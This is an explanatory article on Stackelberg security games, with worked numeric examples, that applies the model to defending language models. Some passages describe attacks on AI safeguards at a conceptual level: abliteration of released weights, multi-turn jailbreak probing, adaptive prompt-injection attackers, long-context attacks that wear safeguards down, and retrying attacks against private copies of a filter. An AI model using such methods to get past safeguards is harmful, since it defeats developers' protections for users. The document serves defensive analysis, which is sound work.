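# Why defences fitted to known attacks favour the attacker in Stackelberg security games

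## What is a Stackelberg security game?

A Stackelberg security game is a mathematical model with two players, a defender and an attacker. The defender has too few resources to protect every target and must first decide how to arrange them. The attacker studies that arrangement and then decides where to strike. Researchers developed the model for airport police, air marshals and coastguards. More recently, some of them have applied it to AI systems, where a company releases a language model with safeguards and outsiders try to get past them.

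Developers often build such safeguards by collecting attacks that have already worked and training or tuning a defence against them. Such a defence can be the best possible response to the collected attacks and still be easy to get past with a method that isn't among them. How much the defender loses as a result depends on who moves first, what each player can see, and what each stands to gain or lose.

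### One guard and two doors

Suppose a building has a front door, a back door and one night guard. The goods behind the front door are worth £6,000, and those behind the back door are worth £3,000. The guard can stand at only one door, and a burglar who meets the guard leaves with nothing. The building's owner is the defender, who decides how to post the guard. The burglar is the attacker, who watches the building for a few weeks and then picks a door.

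If the guard stands at the front every night, the burglar goes to the back and the owner loses 3. If the guard stands at the back every night, the owner loses 6. Each posting is a pure strategy, meaning one fixed action. The owner can also choose the post by a random draw each evening. This is a mixed strategy, a set of probabilities over the fixed actions. Randomising is useful because the burglar will learn the probabilities from weeks of watching, but not the result of tonight's draw. The probabilities are the owner's commitment, a choice that the other player can observe and rely on.

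The coverage of a door is the probability that the defence stops an attack there. If a fair coin decides where the guard stands, each door has a coverage of 0.5, so the burglar can expect 6 × 0.5 = 3 at the front and 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 at the back. The front door is then the burglar's best response, which is the choice that gives a player the most when the other player's choice is fixed. The owner loses 3 on average, the same as if the guard always stood at the front. The owner can do better by weighting the draw so that the guard is at the front on 60% of nights. The burglar then expects 2.4 at the front and 1.8 at the back, so the front is still the best response, but the owner's average loss falls to 2.4.

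The general model works the same way with more numbers. Sinha, Fang and colleagues (2018), in *Stackelberg Security Games*, a survey of the field, attach four payoffs to every target: what the defender gets from an attack there with and without cover, and what the attacker gets in the same two cases. If c is the coverage of a target, then the defender's expected payoff from an attack on it is

c × (payoff with cover) + (1 − c) × (payoff without cover),

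and the attacker's has the same form. The model assumes only that the defender does better when the attacked target has cover and that the attacker does better when it has none. A foiled attack may still hurt. In the survey's worked example, with four targets and two guards, an attack on the fourth target costs the defender 10 without cover and 2 with it, while the attacker gains 10 or loses 5.

The burglary is a zero-sum game because the owner loses whatever the burglar gains, but security games need not be zero-sum. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011) point out in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* that an attacker may switch from a sensitive, heavily defended target to an undefended one that the defender hardly values, and that this can leave both players better off. An attacker may also care about things that matter little to the defender, such as the cost of the attack or its propaganda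 value.

Coverage is more complicated when one resource protects several targets. An air marshal has to end a tour where it started, so covering an outbound flight means covering a return flight too. Suppose there are three flights, and the defender tosses a coin between a tour that covers the first and second and a tour that covers the second and third. The coverages are then 0.5, 1 and 0.5. Some other combinations seem feasible, but no set of tours can produce them.

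The standard solution to such a game is the strong Stackelberg equilibrium. It pairs the defender's optimal commitment, given that the attacker will respond as well as possible, with that response. When several targets are equally good for the attacker, the definition has the attacker choose the one that is best for the defender. This assumption is mostly a technical convenience because, as Korzhyk and colleagues explain, the defender can generally make the attacker strictly prefer that target by shifting the probabilities slightly.

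### From rival firms to airport police

The model is named after the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 described a market in which one firm leads and another follows. In Antoine Cournot's older model, two firms choose how much to produce at the same time. Von Stackelberg had the leader choose first, so it could predict how the follower would react to each possible choice and pick the one with the best result. Iqbal, Chappell and Abbott (2025), in *Analytical Stackelberg Resource Allocation in Sequential Attacker–Defender Games*, cite the early American car industry, where General Motors led and Ford and Chrysler followed. They also warn that the model assumes the leader makes a commitment that the follower can observe perfectly, and that noisy observation or partial commitment can make moving first harder to distinguish from moving simultaneously.

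Security researchers took up the idea in the 2000s, replacing the leading firm with a police force and the quantity of goods with a patrol schedule. The first well-known use was ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring over Routes). Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using the program in August 2007 to place vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport, and in November 2007 to assign dog patrols to the terminals. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) explains that the police could not watch every road at all hours, and that anyone patient enough could learn a fixed timetable and plan around it. Plain randomness was not enough either, since an attack on one part of an airport may cause financial loss and an attack on another may kill people. ARMOR therefore weighted its random schedules by what was at stake, and allowed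 for several types of adversary, from petty criminals to terrorists, with a probability for each. The Federal Air Marshal Service followed in 2009 with a scheduler named IRIS, and the US Coast Guard later adopted one for port patrols.

Pita and colleagues claimed that ARMOR made the best use of a given number of officers and dogs, provided that the payoffs in the model were accurate. They did not claim that it made the airport safe. The guarantee also depended on an accurate list of targets, but that part of the model was never in much doubt because the police knew how many roads led into the airport.

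### What takes the place of a door

The defender in an AI security game is usually a developer or an organisation that runs a model. Its commitment is whatever it deploys to the public, such as the trained model, a filter on inputs or outputs, or limits on which tools the model may use. Attackers can then examine what it has deployed. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) describes an unusually clear example involving "abliteration", which means editing a model's internal weights so that it stops refusing harmful requests. The defender edits the weights first and releases the resulting file. The attacker, who has that file, then chooses the attack that best balances harmful compliance against damage to the model's abilities and the cost of the attack. Nobody can recall the file once others have copied it, so releasing it is nearly a textbook case of commitment.

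A model that runs on its owner's servers reveals less, because attackers see only its answers, but they can query it as often as the owner allows. Han and Zhu (2025), in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, apply the game to jailbreaking, or wording prompts so that a model breaks its safety rules. Their attacker probes the model turn by turn. If the model refuses a dangerous request and offers a harmless alternative, it avoids the immediate failure but gives the attacker something to build the next prompt on. A successful jailbreak is worth +1 to the attacker and −1 to the defender, and every other outcome is worth 0 to both.

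In AI security, the targets can be areas of use or methods of attack instead of physical places. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) takes areas of use as the targets, and proposes using security games to divide scarce human and automated reviewers among fields such as coding, medicine and law. Treating methods of attack as the targets suits the study of defences better. A single attack is too small a unit, because blocking one malicious prompt does little if a paraphrase still works. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) therefore separates individual attacks from groups of attacks that one repair can deal with. Here, an attack family is a group of attacks that exploit the same weakness in the same way. Each family takes the place of a door, and its coverage is the probability that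 an attack from it fails.

Security games fit language models imperfectly, and the biggest problem is counting the possible attacks. An airport has a known number of entrances, but Kim and colleagues concede that deployed language models lack the "well-defined, discrete targets" of the original games, and Han and Zhu call the space of prompts unbounded. Strictly speaking, the number of texts up to a fixed length is finite, though enormous, but that length keeps increasing. Majumdar and Chavan note that when developers lengthen the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), they admit attacks that were previously impossible to express, such as prompts that wear down a model's safeguards with a long run of examples. Sorting attacks into families shortens the list but doesn't complete it, because someone usually has to find one attack from a family before the family can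 be listed.

The assumption that the attacker can observe the defender's policy is another weak point, though a less damaging one. Korzhyk and colleagues noted that in physical security, some measures, such as undercover officers, are hard to see, and some attackers will not make the effort to find out about them. Kim and colleagues accept that an attacker will rarely know an auditing policy in full, but defend the assumption as conservative because a policy that survives partial leakage will probably do well in milder conditions. That seems right, but the assumption only protects the defender against overestimating secrecy, not against a mistake in the list of targets.

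When developers fix a language model's defences in advance, the defender moves first. Training sets the rule that produces the model's answers, so a developer who cannot retrain between prompts has already committed to a reply to every prompt, including those nobody has thought of yet. *MAGIC* (2026) describes the testing of language models as a game in which the attacker moves first, by writing a prompt, and the defender answers after seeing it. That is the order within a single exchange, and it mostly stops conflicting with the defender moving first once the model's answer is distinguished from the rule that produces it.

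The basic game allows only one attack on one target, so it leaves out an advantage that prompt attackers often have. A burglar who meets the guard may not get another night, but someone whose prompt fails can often send another. Korzhyk and colleagues found that several convenient properties of security games no longer hold when an attacker can hit more than one target, so a coverage of 0.9 may protect much less against prompt attacks than against burglars.

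### Attacks on the list and off it

The textbook game gives both players the same set of targets, but a defender of an AI system has to draw up the set and may leave things out. The assumed attack set is the set of attacks that the defender considered when choosing the defence. An unforeseen attack is one that the attacker can use but that this set omits. Even a method that has circulated for years is unforeseen if the defender never took it into account. In the two-door building, a break-in through a skylight would be unforeseen if the owner had considered only the doors, even if the guard's nights were divided perfectly between them.

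A best-response defence is one chosen because it is optimal against a particular attack or a specified list of attacks, so it may not be optimal against others.

An adaptive attacker changes method in response to the defence. The attacker in a Stackelberg game is adaptive by definition, but the attackers in many tests of AI defences are not. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) criticises the common practice of testing defences on a fixed collection of old prompts that worked against earlier models when first published. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) instead describes an automated attacker that runs on a language model and revises its approach over hundreds of rounds based on the defender's responses. (Prompt injection means slipping instructions into the text that a model processes.) An attack can be adaptive without being unforeseen. A burglar who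 moves from the front door to the back is adapting, even if the owner had already listed both doors as ways in.

### Two attack families

A small example with two attack families shows how these pieces interact. The defender loses 10 if an attack from family A succeeds and 8 if an attack from family B succeeds. The game is zero-sum, so the attacker gains what the defender loses, and a failed attack is worth nothing to either player. The defender splits one unit of effort, giving a to family A and b to family B, so that a + b = 1. Coverage equals effort, so an attack from A fails with probability a and one from B with probability b. The attacker sees the split and then makes one attack.

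The defender's expected loss is therefore 10 × (1 − a) if the attacker uses A and 8 × (1 − b) if the attacker uses B. An even split gives expected losses of 5 and 4, so the attacker would choose A.

The figures are invented, and two of the assumptions are stronger than they look. The first is that effort against A does nothing to stop B, although in practice one repair may weaken several kinds of attack. The second is that each unit of effort adds the same amount of coverage, although real defenders may find the last tenth much harder to cover than the first. For now, the assumed attack set contains only families A and B, and the attacker can use no others.

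## How should a defender who moves first choose a defence?

If the defender splits effort evenly, the attacker uses family A and the defender loses 5. Moving effort from B to A reduces that loss until A has so much coverage that the attacker would rather use B, so the defender should stop at that point. Trial and error can find it when there are only two families. Real games have many more attacks, and attackers whose gains differ from the defender's losses, so a general method helps.

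### Finding the best commitment

The method has to find a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. In Korzhyk and colleagues' full definition, the attacker's half of the equilibrium is a rule for how the attacker would respond to every possible defence. The rule has to cover even the defences that the defender rejects, because the defender can only reject them after working out how the attacker would respond.

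The calculation is awkward because a tiny change in coverage can make the attacker switch to a different attack. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) describes a way round this by fixing the attacker's response first. For each attack, the defender considers only the defences against which that attack is a best response, and finds the one that is best for the defender. The defender then compares the results for all the attacks and chooses the best. If no defence makes a particular attack a best response, the defender can ignore that attack.

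In the example, the defender can start with family A. An attack from A is worth 10(1 − a) to the attacker, and an attack from B is worth 8(1 − b), which equals 8a because a + b = 1. A is therefore a best response when 10(1 − a) ≥ 8a, which means a ≤ 5/9. The defender loses 10(1 − a) in this range, so the best choice is the largest a, 5/9, which gives a loss of 10 × 4/9, or about 4.44.

Family B is a best response when a is at least 5/9. The defender then loses 8a, which is smallest when a is 5/9, again giving a loss of 4.44. In both cases, the defender's best choice is to put 5/9 of the effort on A and 4/9 on B.

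They agree because the game is zero-sum. Suppose instead that the defender still loses 10 from a successful attack from A, but the attacker gains only 4. A is a best response only when 4(1 − a) is at least 8a, so a can be no more than 1/3, and the defender loses at least 6.67. If the defender makes B the best response, a must be at least 1/3, and the loss can be as low as 8 × 1/3 = 2.67. The second option is better, so the defender commits 1/3 to A and 2/3 to B. Most of the effort goes to the less damaging family because the attacker gains more from it.

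When a is exactly 1/3, the attacker is indifferent between the two families. The defender loses 2.67 if the attacker chooses B, but 6.67 if the attacker chooses A. If the defender raises a to 0.34, B is worth 2.72 to the attacker and A only 2.64, so the attacker chooses B. The defender then loses 2.72, but this no longer depends on how the attacker breaks ties.

Each step of the method is a linear program, a problem in which both the quantity to optimise and the constraints are linear. For an attack t, it reads:

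- maximise the defender's expected payoff when the attacker uses t;
- make the attacker's expected payoff from t at least as high as from any other attack;
- choose probabilities that are at least 0 and add up to 1.

In *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, Conitzer and Korzhyk show how to merge these programs into a single larger one. A zero-sum game needs only one small program, and *Deterministic Stackelberg Strategies in Robotaxi Assignment Games* (2026) draws the same contrast. In the original example, the defender looks for the smallest v that is at least 10(1 − a) and at least 8(1 − b), with a + b = 1.

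Computers solve linear programs quickly relative to the programs' size, but the programs can be huge. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that the number of ways to arrange a defender's resources grows exponentially in security games. If the defender is also unsure which of several types of attacker they face, the problem is hard to solve even when every arrangement is listed.

The solution to the zero-sum example makes A and B equally attractive. Iqbal and colleagues derive formulas that equalise the attacker's prospects in this way for any number of assets, provided that the resulting probabilities lie between 0 and 1, which they don't always do. If the defender's list had a third family that could do damage of only 2, for example, equalising all three would require negative coverage of the third. The defender should instead leave it uncovered, since the attacker already expects 4.44 from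 attacking either of the other two.

Korzhyk and colleagues give a rule that handles such cases when the defender's resources are interchangeable and each can protect any single target. The defender covers only the targets that, without cover, would be worth at least as much to the attacker as the level to which the defence holds the attacker's expected gain. Each of these receives

coverage = (attacker's gain without cover − level) ÷ (attacker's gain without cover − attacker's gain with cover).

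With a level of 4.44, family A gets 5.56 ÷ 10 and family B gets 3.56 ÷ 8, which are the same 5/9 and 4/9.

### Moving first and being predictable

The defender can achieve a coverage of 5/9 in two ways, with the same expected loss. It can build two partial defences, each of which stops some of the attacks in its family, or it can draw lots before each attack and put the whole effort into one family, choosing A with probability 5/9. Suppose the defender can do neither and must openly give one family complete protection. It loses 8 if it protects A, because the attacker then uses B, and 10 if it protects B. The better of these choices still loses 3.56 more than the best split.

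The defender can hold the loss to 4.44 whichever side moves first, so moving first does not explain the extra 3.56. If the attacker moves first and openly commits to one family, the defender puts all the effort there and the attacker gains nothing. The attacker does better by committing to a random draw that picks A with probability q and B otherwise. The defender knows q but not the result of the draw, and loses 8(1 − q) by protecting A or 10q by protecting B. The defender will choose the smaller loss, so the attacker's best plan is to make the two equal. That happens at q = 4/9, where the defender loses 4.44.

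| Who commits first | To what | Defender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Defender | Complete protection of one family | 8 |
| Defender | The best split or random draw | 4.44 |
| Attacker | One family | 0 |
| Attacker | The best random draw | 4.44 |

The loss is also 4.44 if both players choose at the same time and each uses these probabilities. These two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could do better by switching alone.

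These figures agree because of the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928 for any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions. It states that the highest expected payoff one player can guarantee with a mixed strategy equals the lowest to which the other can hold that player. Conitzer concludes that committing to an optimal mixed strategy in such a game neither hurts nor helps the player who commits. In his example of rock-paper-scissors, a player who announces "rock" will lose, but one who announces an equal chance of playing each move gives the opponent no advantage.

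In the A and B game, then, the defender loses nothing by moving first, but loses 3.56 by being predictable. The attacker may know the probabilities as long as the result of the draw stays hidden until the attack. Conitzer stresses that this is different from randomly choosing a fixed action to commit to and then revealing it, since the follower sees the result before responding. A developer who randomly picks which family to guard, builds that defence into a model and publishes the weights gains nothing from the random choice, because anyone with the weights can find out which family was left unguarded.

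Partial defences have a similar weakness when attackers can test them in private. A filter may stop 5/9 of the attacks in a family when attackers choose among them blindly, but it will stop none of the attacks that someone has already got past a private copy of it. Its coverage is then much lower than the defender thinks. A hosted model is in a better position because its owner can randomise the defence for each request, for example by choosing at random which checks to run.

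Computer security has a version of this called moving target defence, in which the defender keeps switching a system between configurations, such as different operating systems or network addresses. In *Spatial-Temporal Moving Target Defense*, Li, Shen and Zheng (2020) model it as a Stackelberg game in which the attacker knows the defender's switching probabilities and the previous configuration, but not the current one. They assume that a persistent attacker will learn the probabilities by probing, so the defence has to work even if they aren't secret. Each switch also has drawbacks, which the defender has to weigh against the extra uncertainty it creates for the attacker.

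### What commitment adds when interests differ

Outside zero-sum games, moving first can be an advantage. Korzhyk and colleagues show this with a small game that Conitzer also uses. The leader chooses Up or Down and the follower chooses Left or Right. In each cell, the leader's payoff comes first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players choose at the same time, the leader should play Up, which gives the leader 1 more than Down whatever the follower does. The follower can work this out and plays Left, so the leader gets 1.

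If the leader commits to Down first, the follower's best response is Right, and the leader gets 2. The leader can do even better by committing to a mixed strategy. If the leader plays Up with probability p, the follower expects p from Left and 1 − p from Right, so Right is a best response when p is at most 1/2. The leader then expects 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, and sets p to 1/2 for a payoff of 2.5. The follower is indifferent at that point, but a leader who plays Up 49% of the time can be sure the follower will choose Right and still expects 2.49.

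The commitment works because the leader cannot go back on it. As Conitzer notes, a leader who merely says "Down" would always gain by playing Up instead, and a follower who expects this will play Left.

This game differs from a security game because Up is better for the leader in every case, whereas no single posting of a guard is best whichever door the burglar picks. But commitment can also help the defender in a security game. In the version of the A and B game where A is worth only 4 to the attacker, a defender who commits in public gives 1/3 to A and loses 2.67. If neither player can see the other's choice, the defender gives the same 1/3 to A in equilibrium, but the attacker uses A with probability 4/9 and the defender loses 4.44. The defender does better when the attacker sees the defence, because the attacker then has no need to randomise and can settle on B.

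Von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, studied two-player games with finitely many actions, in which a leader can commit to any mixed strategy and a follower observes it and plays a best response. They proved that the leader does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, and at least as well as in any correlated equilibrium, where the players coordinate by following signals from a common source. The Nash result holds because the leader can always commit to its strategy from the Nash equilibrium, and it then does at least as well as in that equilibrium if the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour.

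Without that assumption about ties, the leader's payoff may lie anywhere in an interval, and von Stengel and Zamir compare the whole interval with the range of equilibrium payoffs. In most games the interval is a single number. The limit to two players is more serious, because they found in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (2010) that most of their conclusions fail with three or more. The result therefore does not automatically extend to a developer who faces several attackers with different aims.

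The leader must also be free to randomise. In the zero-sum A and B game, a defender limited to all-or-nothing protection loses 8, but would lose only 4.44 in the simultaneous game. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) finds that, in two-player games without certain coincidental ties, if the optimal commitment is a single fixed action, it forms a Nash equilibrium with the follower's best response. A leader can therefore do better than in every Nash equilibrium of such a game only if the optimal commitment is randomised.

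To steer an attacker towards the less harmful attack, the defender has to know what the attacker wants. If the defender believes that A is worth 4 to the attacker but it is really worth 10, committing 1/3 to A leads the attacker to choose A, and the defender's expected loss is 6.67. The more cautious split of 5/9 and 4/9 limits the loss to 4.44 whatever the attacker's motives, provided the attacker can choose only from these two families. A defender who knows little about the attackers should probably prefer this split. The attacker needs to know much less because, as Korzhyk and colleagues observe, someone who can see the defence can respond to it without knowing the defender's payoffs.

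### When the attacker may not be watching

Some attackers never study the defence, and the best defence against attackers who do may be a poor one against those who don't.

Korzhyk and colleagues found a condition under which the dilemma disappears. The condition, which they call SSAS ("subsets of schedules are schedules"), is that a resource that can protect a group of targets can also protect any subset of them. When this holds, every defence that is optimal against a watching attacker is also the defender's part of a Nash equilibrium, so the defender can use it without knowing whether the attacker is watching. This works even if the simultaneous game has several equilibria, because in security games the defender's strategy from one is still a best response to the attacker's strategy from another.

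The proof works by contradiction. Suppose the best commitment left the attacker with more than the minimum the defender could enforce. Then some other defence would leave the attacker with less. From there, the defender could remove a little coverage from the targets the attacker originally preferred, until they were only just the most attractive again. These targets would still have more coverage than under the original commitment. The attacker would strike the same targets but fail more often, so the original commitment could not have been the best. The proof relies on SSAS, which lets the defender remove coverage from one target without changing the coverage of the others.

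A counter-example shows what can go wrong without it. One guard can protect either the first and second targets together or the third and fourth together. The attacker never wants the third or fourth. The other payoffs are as follows:

| | Defender, guarded | Defender, unguarded | Attacker, guarded | Attacker, unguarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First target | 10 | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| Second target | −2 | −3 | 3 | 4 |

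The defender would much rather see an attack on the first target. If the attacker is watching, the defender guards the first pair only half the time. Both targets are then worth 3.5 to the attacker, who breaks the tie by attacking the first, and the defender gets 9.5. Guarding the pair more often would make the second target more attractive. If the attacker isn't watching, guarding the pair less often doesn't affect the attacker's choice, so the defender guards it all the time. The attacker attacks the second target and the defender gets −2, compared with −2.5 for guarding the pair half the time.

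The airport checkpoints in Los Angeles meet the condition because each covers one place. Air marshals do not naturally meet it because they have to fly complete tours. In principle, a marshal could travel as an ordinary passenger on one leg, but attackers would have to believe that the marshal would not intervene in a hijacking. AI defences probably include some that meet the condition and some that do not. A developer can usually switch off a filter for one type of request and leave it on for another, but safety training may change how a model handles several types at once, with no way to undo the effect for only one.

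Even where the condition fails, the practical risk may be small. In experiments by Korzhyk and colleagues, the optimal commitment was almost always part of some Nash equilibrium anyway. But when the attacker could hit several targets at once, the optimal commitment was not part of any Nash equilibrium in a relatively large number of games.

### When failed attempts are free

The loss of 4.44 is an average for a single attack. If the attacker loses nothing from a blocked attempt and can make another, that average is a poor predictor of how the whole series will end.

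Suppose the defender keeps to the optimal split and the attacker keeps trying attacks from A until one succeeds. Each attack has a 5/9 chance of failing. If the attempts are independent, the chance that five in a row fail is (5/9)⁵, or about 5%, so the attacker has about a 95% chance of succeeding within five attempts. With B, where coverage is only 4/9, that chance is 98%. If only the first success counts, five attempts from A give the attacker an expected gain of 9.47, more than twice that of a single attempt.

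Under these conditions, randomising protects less and can even be the wrong choice. Suppose an attacker tries A up to four times and, if every attempt fails, tries B once. The expected gain is 10(1 − a⁴) + 8a⁵, which falls steadily as a rises and reaches its minimum of 8 when a is 1. No split can therefore hold the attacker below 8. Complete protection of A holds the attacker to exactly 8, because every attempt at A fails and the first attempt at B succeeds. It is therefore the best defence available against five attacks, although it did poorly against one.

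In the example, the defender can reach complete protection (a coverage of 1) with enough effort, but few real defences can achieve that for a whole family of attacks. If the best attainable coverage of A were 0.95, at least one of five attempts from A would still succeed about 23% of the time.

The assumption of independence can be wrong in either direction. Sending the same prompt five times to a deterministic filter amounts to one attempt, and close paraphrases may fail together. But an attacker may also learn from each refusal and do better next time. The defender can make matters worse by choosing a defence at random once and keeping it. If an attack from A fails, the attacker then knows that B is unprotected, and an attack from B is certain to succeed. Choosing again at random before every attempt prevents this, but it can't bring the five-attempt figure below 95%.

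The defender can also penalise failure, for example by closing accounts after a blocked attack or by making new accounts hard to obtain. Against the optimal split, another attempt from B has a 5/9 chance of gaining 8, for an expected gain of 4.44. Since the attempt fails with probability 4/9, the penalty for failure would have to be 10 to cancel that gain, which is as much as a successful attack from A brings in. A burglar who risks prison may well face a penalty that large, but someone who can open another free account does not.

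## Why does a defence fitted to known attacks help an attacker with a new one?

The split of 5/9 and 4/9 is the defender's best choice against a single attack if the attacker can use only A and B, but it gives no protection against any other attack. *Game theoretical modelling of network/cybersecurity* (2019) points out that a Nash equilibrium assumes the players know every possible move, while some of the largest problems in security come from actions that nobody can anticipate. The Stackelberg solution has the same weakness, because the defender finds it by working through a list of the attacker's options.

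An attack can be called unknown even when the model includes every possible target. Wong (2025), in *Strategic adversarial analysis of a game theory security model*, presents Stackelberg games as a way to prepare for "an unknown future attack". In Wong's model, the defender reinforces some of the nodes in a network, and the attacker then chooses which nodes to disable. The defender doesn't know which nodes the attacker will choose, but knows all the nodes in the network. An unforeseen attack is more like an attack on a node that the model leaves out.

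### Best against what?

Suppose the defender has a log of past attacks, 70% from A and 30% from B, and wants the defence that would have lost the least against them. The average loss on the log is 7(1 − a) + 2.4(1 − b), so a unit of effort saves 7 on A but only 2.4 on B. The defender should put all the effort into A, for an average loss of 2.4. This is a best response to a fixed pattern of attacks, but an attacker who can see the defence will use B every time, and the defender will lose 8 per attack.

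The 5/9 and 4/9 split does better because it accounts for an attacker who switches between A and B. It is the best commitment against the assumed attack set, but the best commitment against every attack available to the attacker may be different. The defender can be sure of finding that commitment only if the assumed set is complete.

A defender who chooses a best response to past attacks is playing like a follower while in the leader's position. A follower can treat the other player's move as fixed because it has already happened, but a leader has to move first. If each player then keeps responding to the other's last move, the defender protects B, the attacker goes back to A, and so on. The A and B game has no equilibrium in fixed actions, and *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) notes that such exchanges cannot settle in games without one.

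A good commitment can also be a best response. The 5/9 and 4/9 split is the defender's strategy in a Nash equilibrium, so it is a best response to the attacker's equilibrium strategy. But every other way of dividing the effort between A and B, including complete protection of A, loses the same 4.44 against that strategy. The split is a better commitment because it still loses only 4.44 after the attacker has seen it and changed plans.

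McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, found the same mistake in reinforcement learning, where systems learn from rewards. They write that nearly all proposed defences target "a specific, known attack", and that an attacker can design a new one for whatever defence is in place. This may be partly because the best defence is so hard to compute. In their model, an attacker can tamper with a system's surroundings, observations, actions or rewards. The time needed to find the best attack on a fixed system grows only as a polynomial in the size of the problem, but finding the best defence is NP-hard in general, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case efficiently. Even this defence is only the best against a predefined set of manipulations.

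### The promised, attainable and actual loss

Three quantities measure the harm from using an incomplete list of attacks. The promised loss is the largest loss that any attack in the assumed set can cause under the chosen defence. The actual loss is the largest loss that any available attack can cause under that same defence. The attainable loss is the actual loss under the best possible defence, which the defender would choose with a complete list.

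They always come in the same order:

promised loss ≤ attainable loss ≤ actual loss.

To prove this, let K be the assumed set and T the set of all available attacks, which includes everything in K. Let d be the best defence against K and e the best defence against T. Then:

- The worst attack in K costs no more under d than under e, because d is the best defence against K.
- Under e, the worst attack in K costs no more than the worst attack in T, because T contains every attack in K. The promised loss is therefore no more than the attainable loss.
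- The worst attack in T costs no more under e than under d, because e is the best defence against T. The attainable loss is therefore no more than the actual loss.

The proof requires every attack in K to be real, because a defender who plans for an attack that nobody can carry out may promise a loss higher than any that can occur. It also requires the defender to have the same defences to choose from in both problems. It doesn't require the game to be zero-sum or the attacks to resemble each other.

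All three are worst cases for the defender, and an attacker with other interests may not choose the worst case. Suppose a new attack is worth 6 to the attacker but causes the defender a loss of only 1. An attacker who would have used A or B will switch to it, and the defender's loss will fall from 4.44 to 1. An unforeseen attack can therefore leave the defender better off, although the defender can hardly rely on that.

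### A third family

Now suppose the attacker can also use family C, which causes the defender a loss of 6 when it succeeds. The game is still zero-sum, and the defender doesn't know about C. Splitting coverage 5/9 and 4/9 between A and B leaves C uncovered, so the attacker can expect 6 from C but only 4.44 from A or B. The attacker therefore chooses C, and the defender loses 6 rather than the predicted 4.44.

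A defender who knew about C would set the coverages so that all three families caused the same expected loss, v. The coverages are then 1 − v/10 for A, 1 − v/8 for B and 1 − v/6 for C. They must add up to 1, so the attainable loss v is 240/47, or about 5.11, with coverages of about 0.49 for A, 0.36 for B and 0.15 for C.

| Assumed attack set | Loss from A | Loss from B | Loss from C | Promised loss | Actual loss |
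|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| A and B | 4.44 | 4.44 | 6 | 4.44 | 6 |
| A, B and C | 5.11 | 5.11 | 5.11 | 5.11 | 5.11 |

The defence fitted to A alone performs perfectly against A but has the highest actual loss of the three. Ranking the defences by promised loss gives the reverse of their ranking by actual loss.

With A and B on the list, the actual loss exceeds the promised loss by 1.56. Of this, 0.66 would remain even if the defender had known about C, because the defender must spread one unit of effort over three families instead of two. The other 0.89 comes from leaving C off the list.

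The defence helps the attacker only by comparison with the best defence, because effort that should have gone to C has gone to A and B. It doesn't make C more powerful, since C would be worth 6 with no defence at all, and it leaves the defender much better off than doing nothing, which would lose 10 to an attack from A. Knowing about C would improve the defence only if the defender used that knowledge well. A defender who knew about all three families and divided the effort equally would lose 6.67 to A, which is more than the 6 lost by a defender who had never heard of C.

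McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, used similar bounds to plan routes for a robot avoiding an opponent's sensors, in games too large to solve directly. Their program solves a small game with only a few routes and sensor placements, then searches the full game for each side's best reply to the other's strategy in that solution. The two replies give a lower and an upper bound on the value of the full game. The program adds both replies to the small game and repeats the process until the bounds meet. In one test with 328 possible placements, this took 47 rounds and 8.4 seconds, while solving the whole game at once took 104.2 seconds.

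If such a program started with only A and B, it would find a lower bound of 4.44 and an upper bound of 6. Once it had added C and protection against C, both bounds would be 5.11. But to get the upper bound, the program has to find C by searching all the attacks, so a defender who can't do that search doesn't know the actual loss, only the promised one.

### Errors in the list and errors in the values

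A defender can also make the opposite mistake and guard against an attack that doesn't exist. If the defender plans for C but the attacker can use only A and B, the loss is 5.11 instead of 4.44. This increase of 0.66 is smaller than the 0.89 increase from leaving out a real C. The defender also loses exactly the 5.11 it expected.

In *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks*, Mutzari, Deb and colleagues (2025) argue for assuming a strong attacker. In their model, a city uses its own drones to defend against attacking drones, and the attacker knows the defender's probabilities. They warn that the consequences can be severe if a defence relies on a limit the attacker doesn't have. In their view, overestimating the attacker may weaken the defence overall, but the damage stays within what the model predicts.

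That is a good argument for a defender who wants a reliable upper limit on the loss, but a weaker one for a defender who wants the lowest average loss. If the attacker has C with probability p, ignoring C gives an expected loss of 4.44 + 1.56p and planning for it gives 5.11, so planning for C is better only if p is more than about 43%. Giving C a smaller share of the effort doesn't help, because the expected loss changes in a straight line between the two plans. A defender who added every imaginable attack would spread the effort very thinly.

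Getting a value wrong usually does less harm than leaving an attack out. Suppose a successful attack from B causes a loss of 8.8 instead of the 8 that the defender assumed. Under the usual split, the loss from B is then 4.89, 10% more than expected. Partial coverage of B reduces the effect of the mistake, but an attack that isn't on the list has no coverage, so the defender bears the full loss. When Mutzari and colleagues shifted the values of targets by 10% in six cities, keeping the targets themselves the same, their method still did better than a simpler one in every city.

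### When the missing attack makes no difference

If C were worth less than 4.44, leaving it off the list would make no difference, because the best defence would leave it uncovered anyway. As C's value rises above 4.44, the actual loss grows much faster than the loss under the best defence.

| Value of C | Promised loss | Attainable loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.44 | 4.44 | 4.44 |
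| 6 | 4.44 | 5.11 | 6 |
| 8 | 4.44 | 5.71 | 8 |
| 10 | 4.44 | 6.15 | 10 |
| 20 | 4.44 | 7.27 | 20 |

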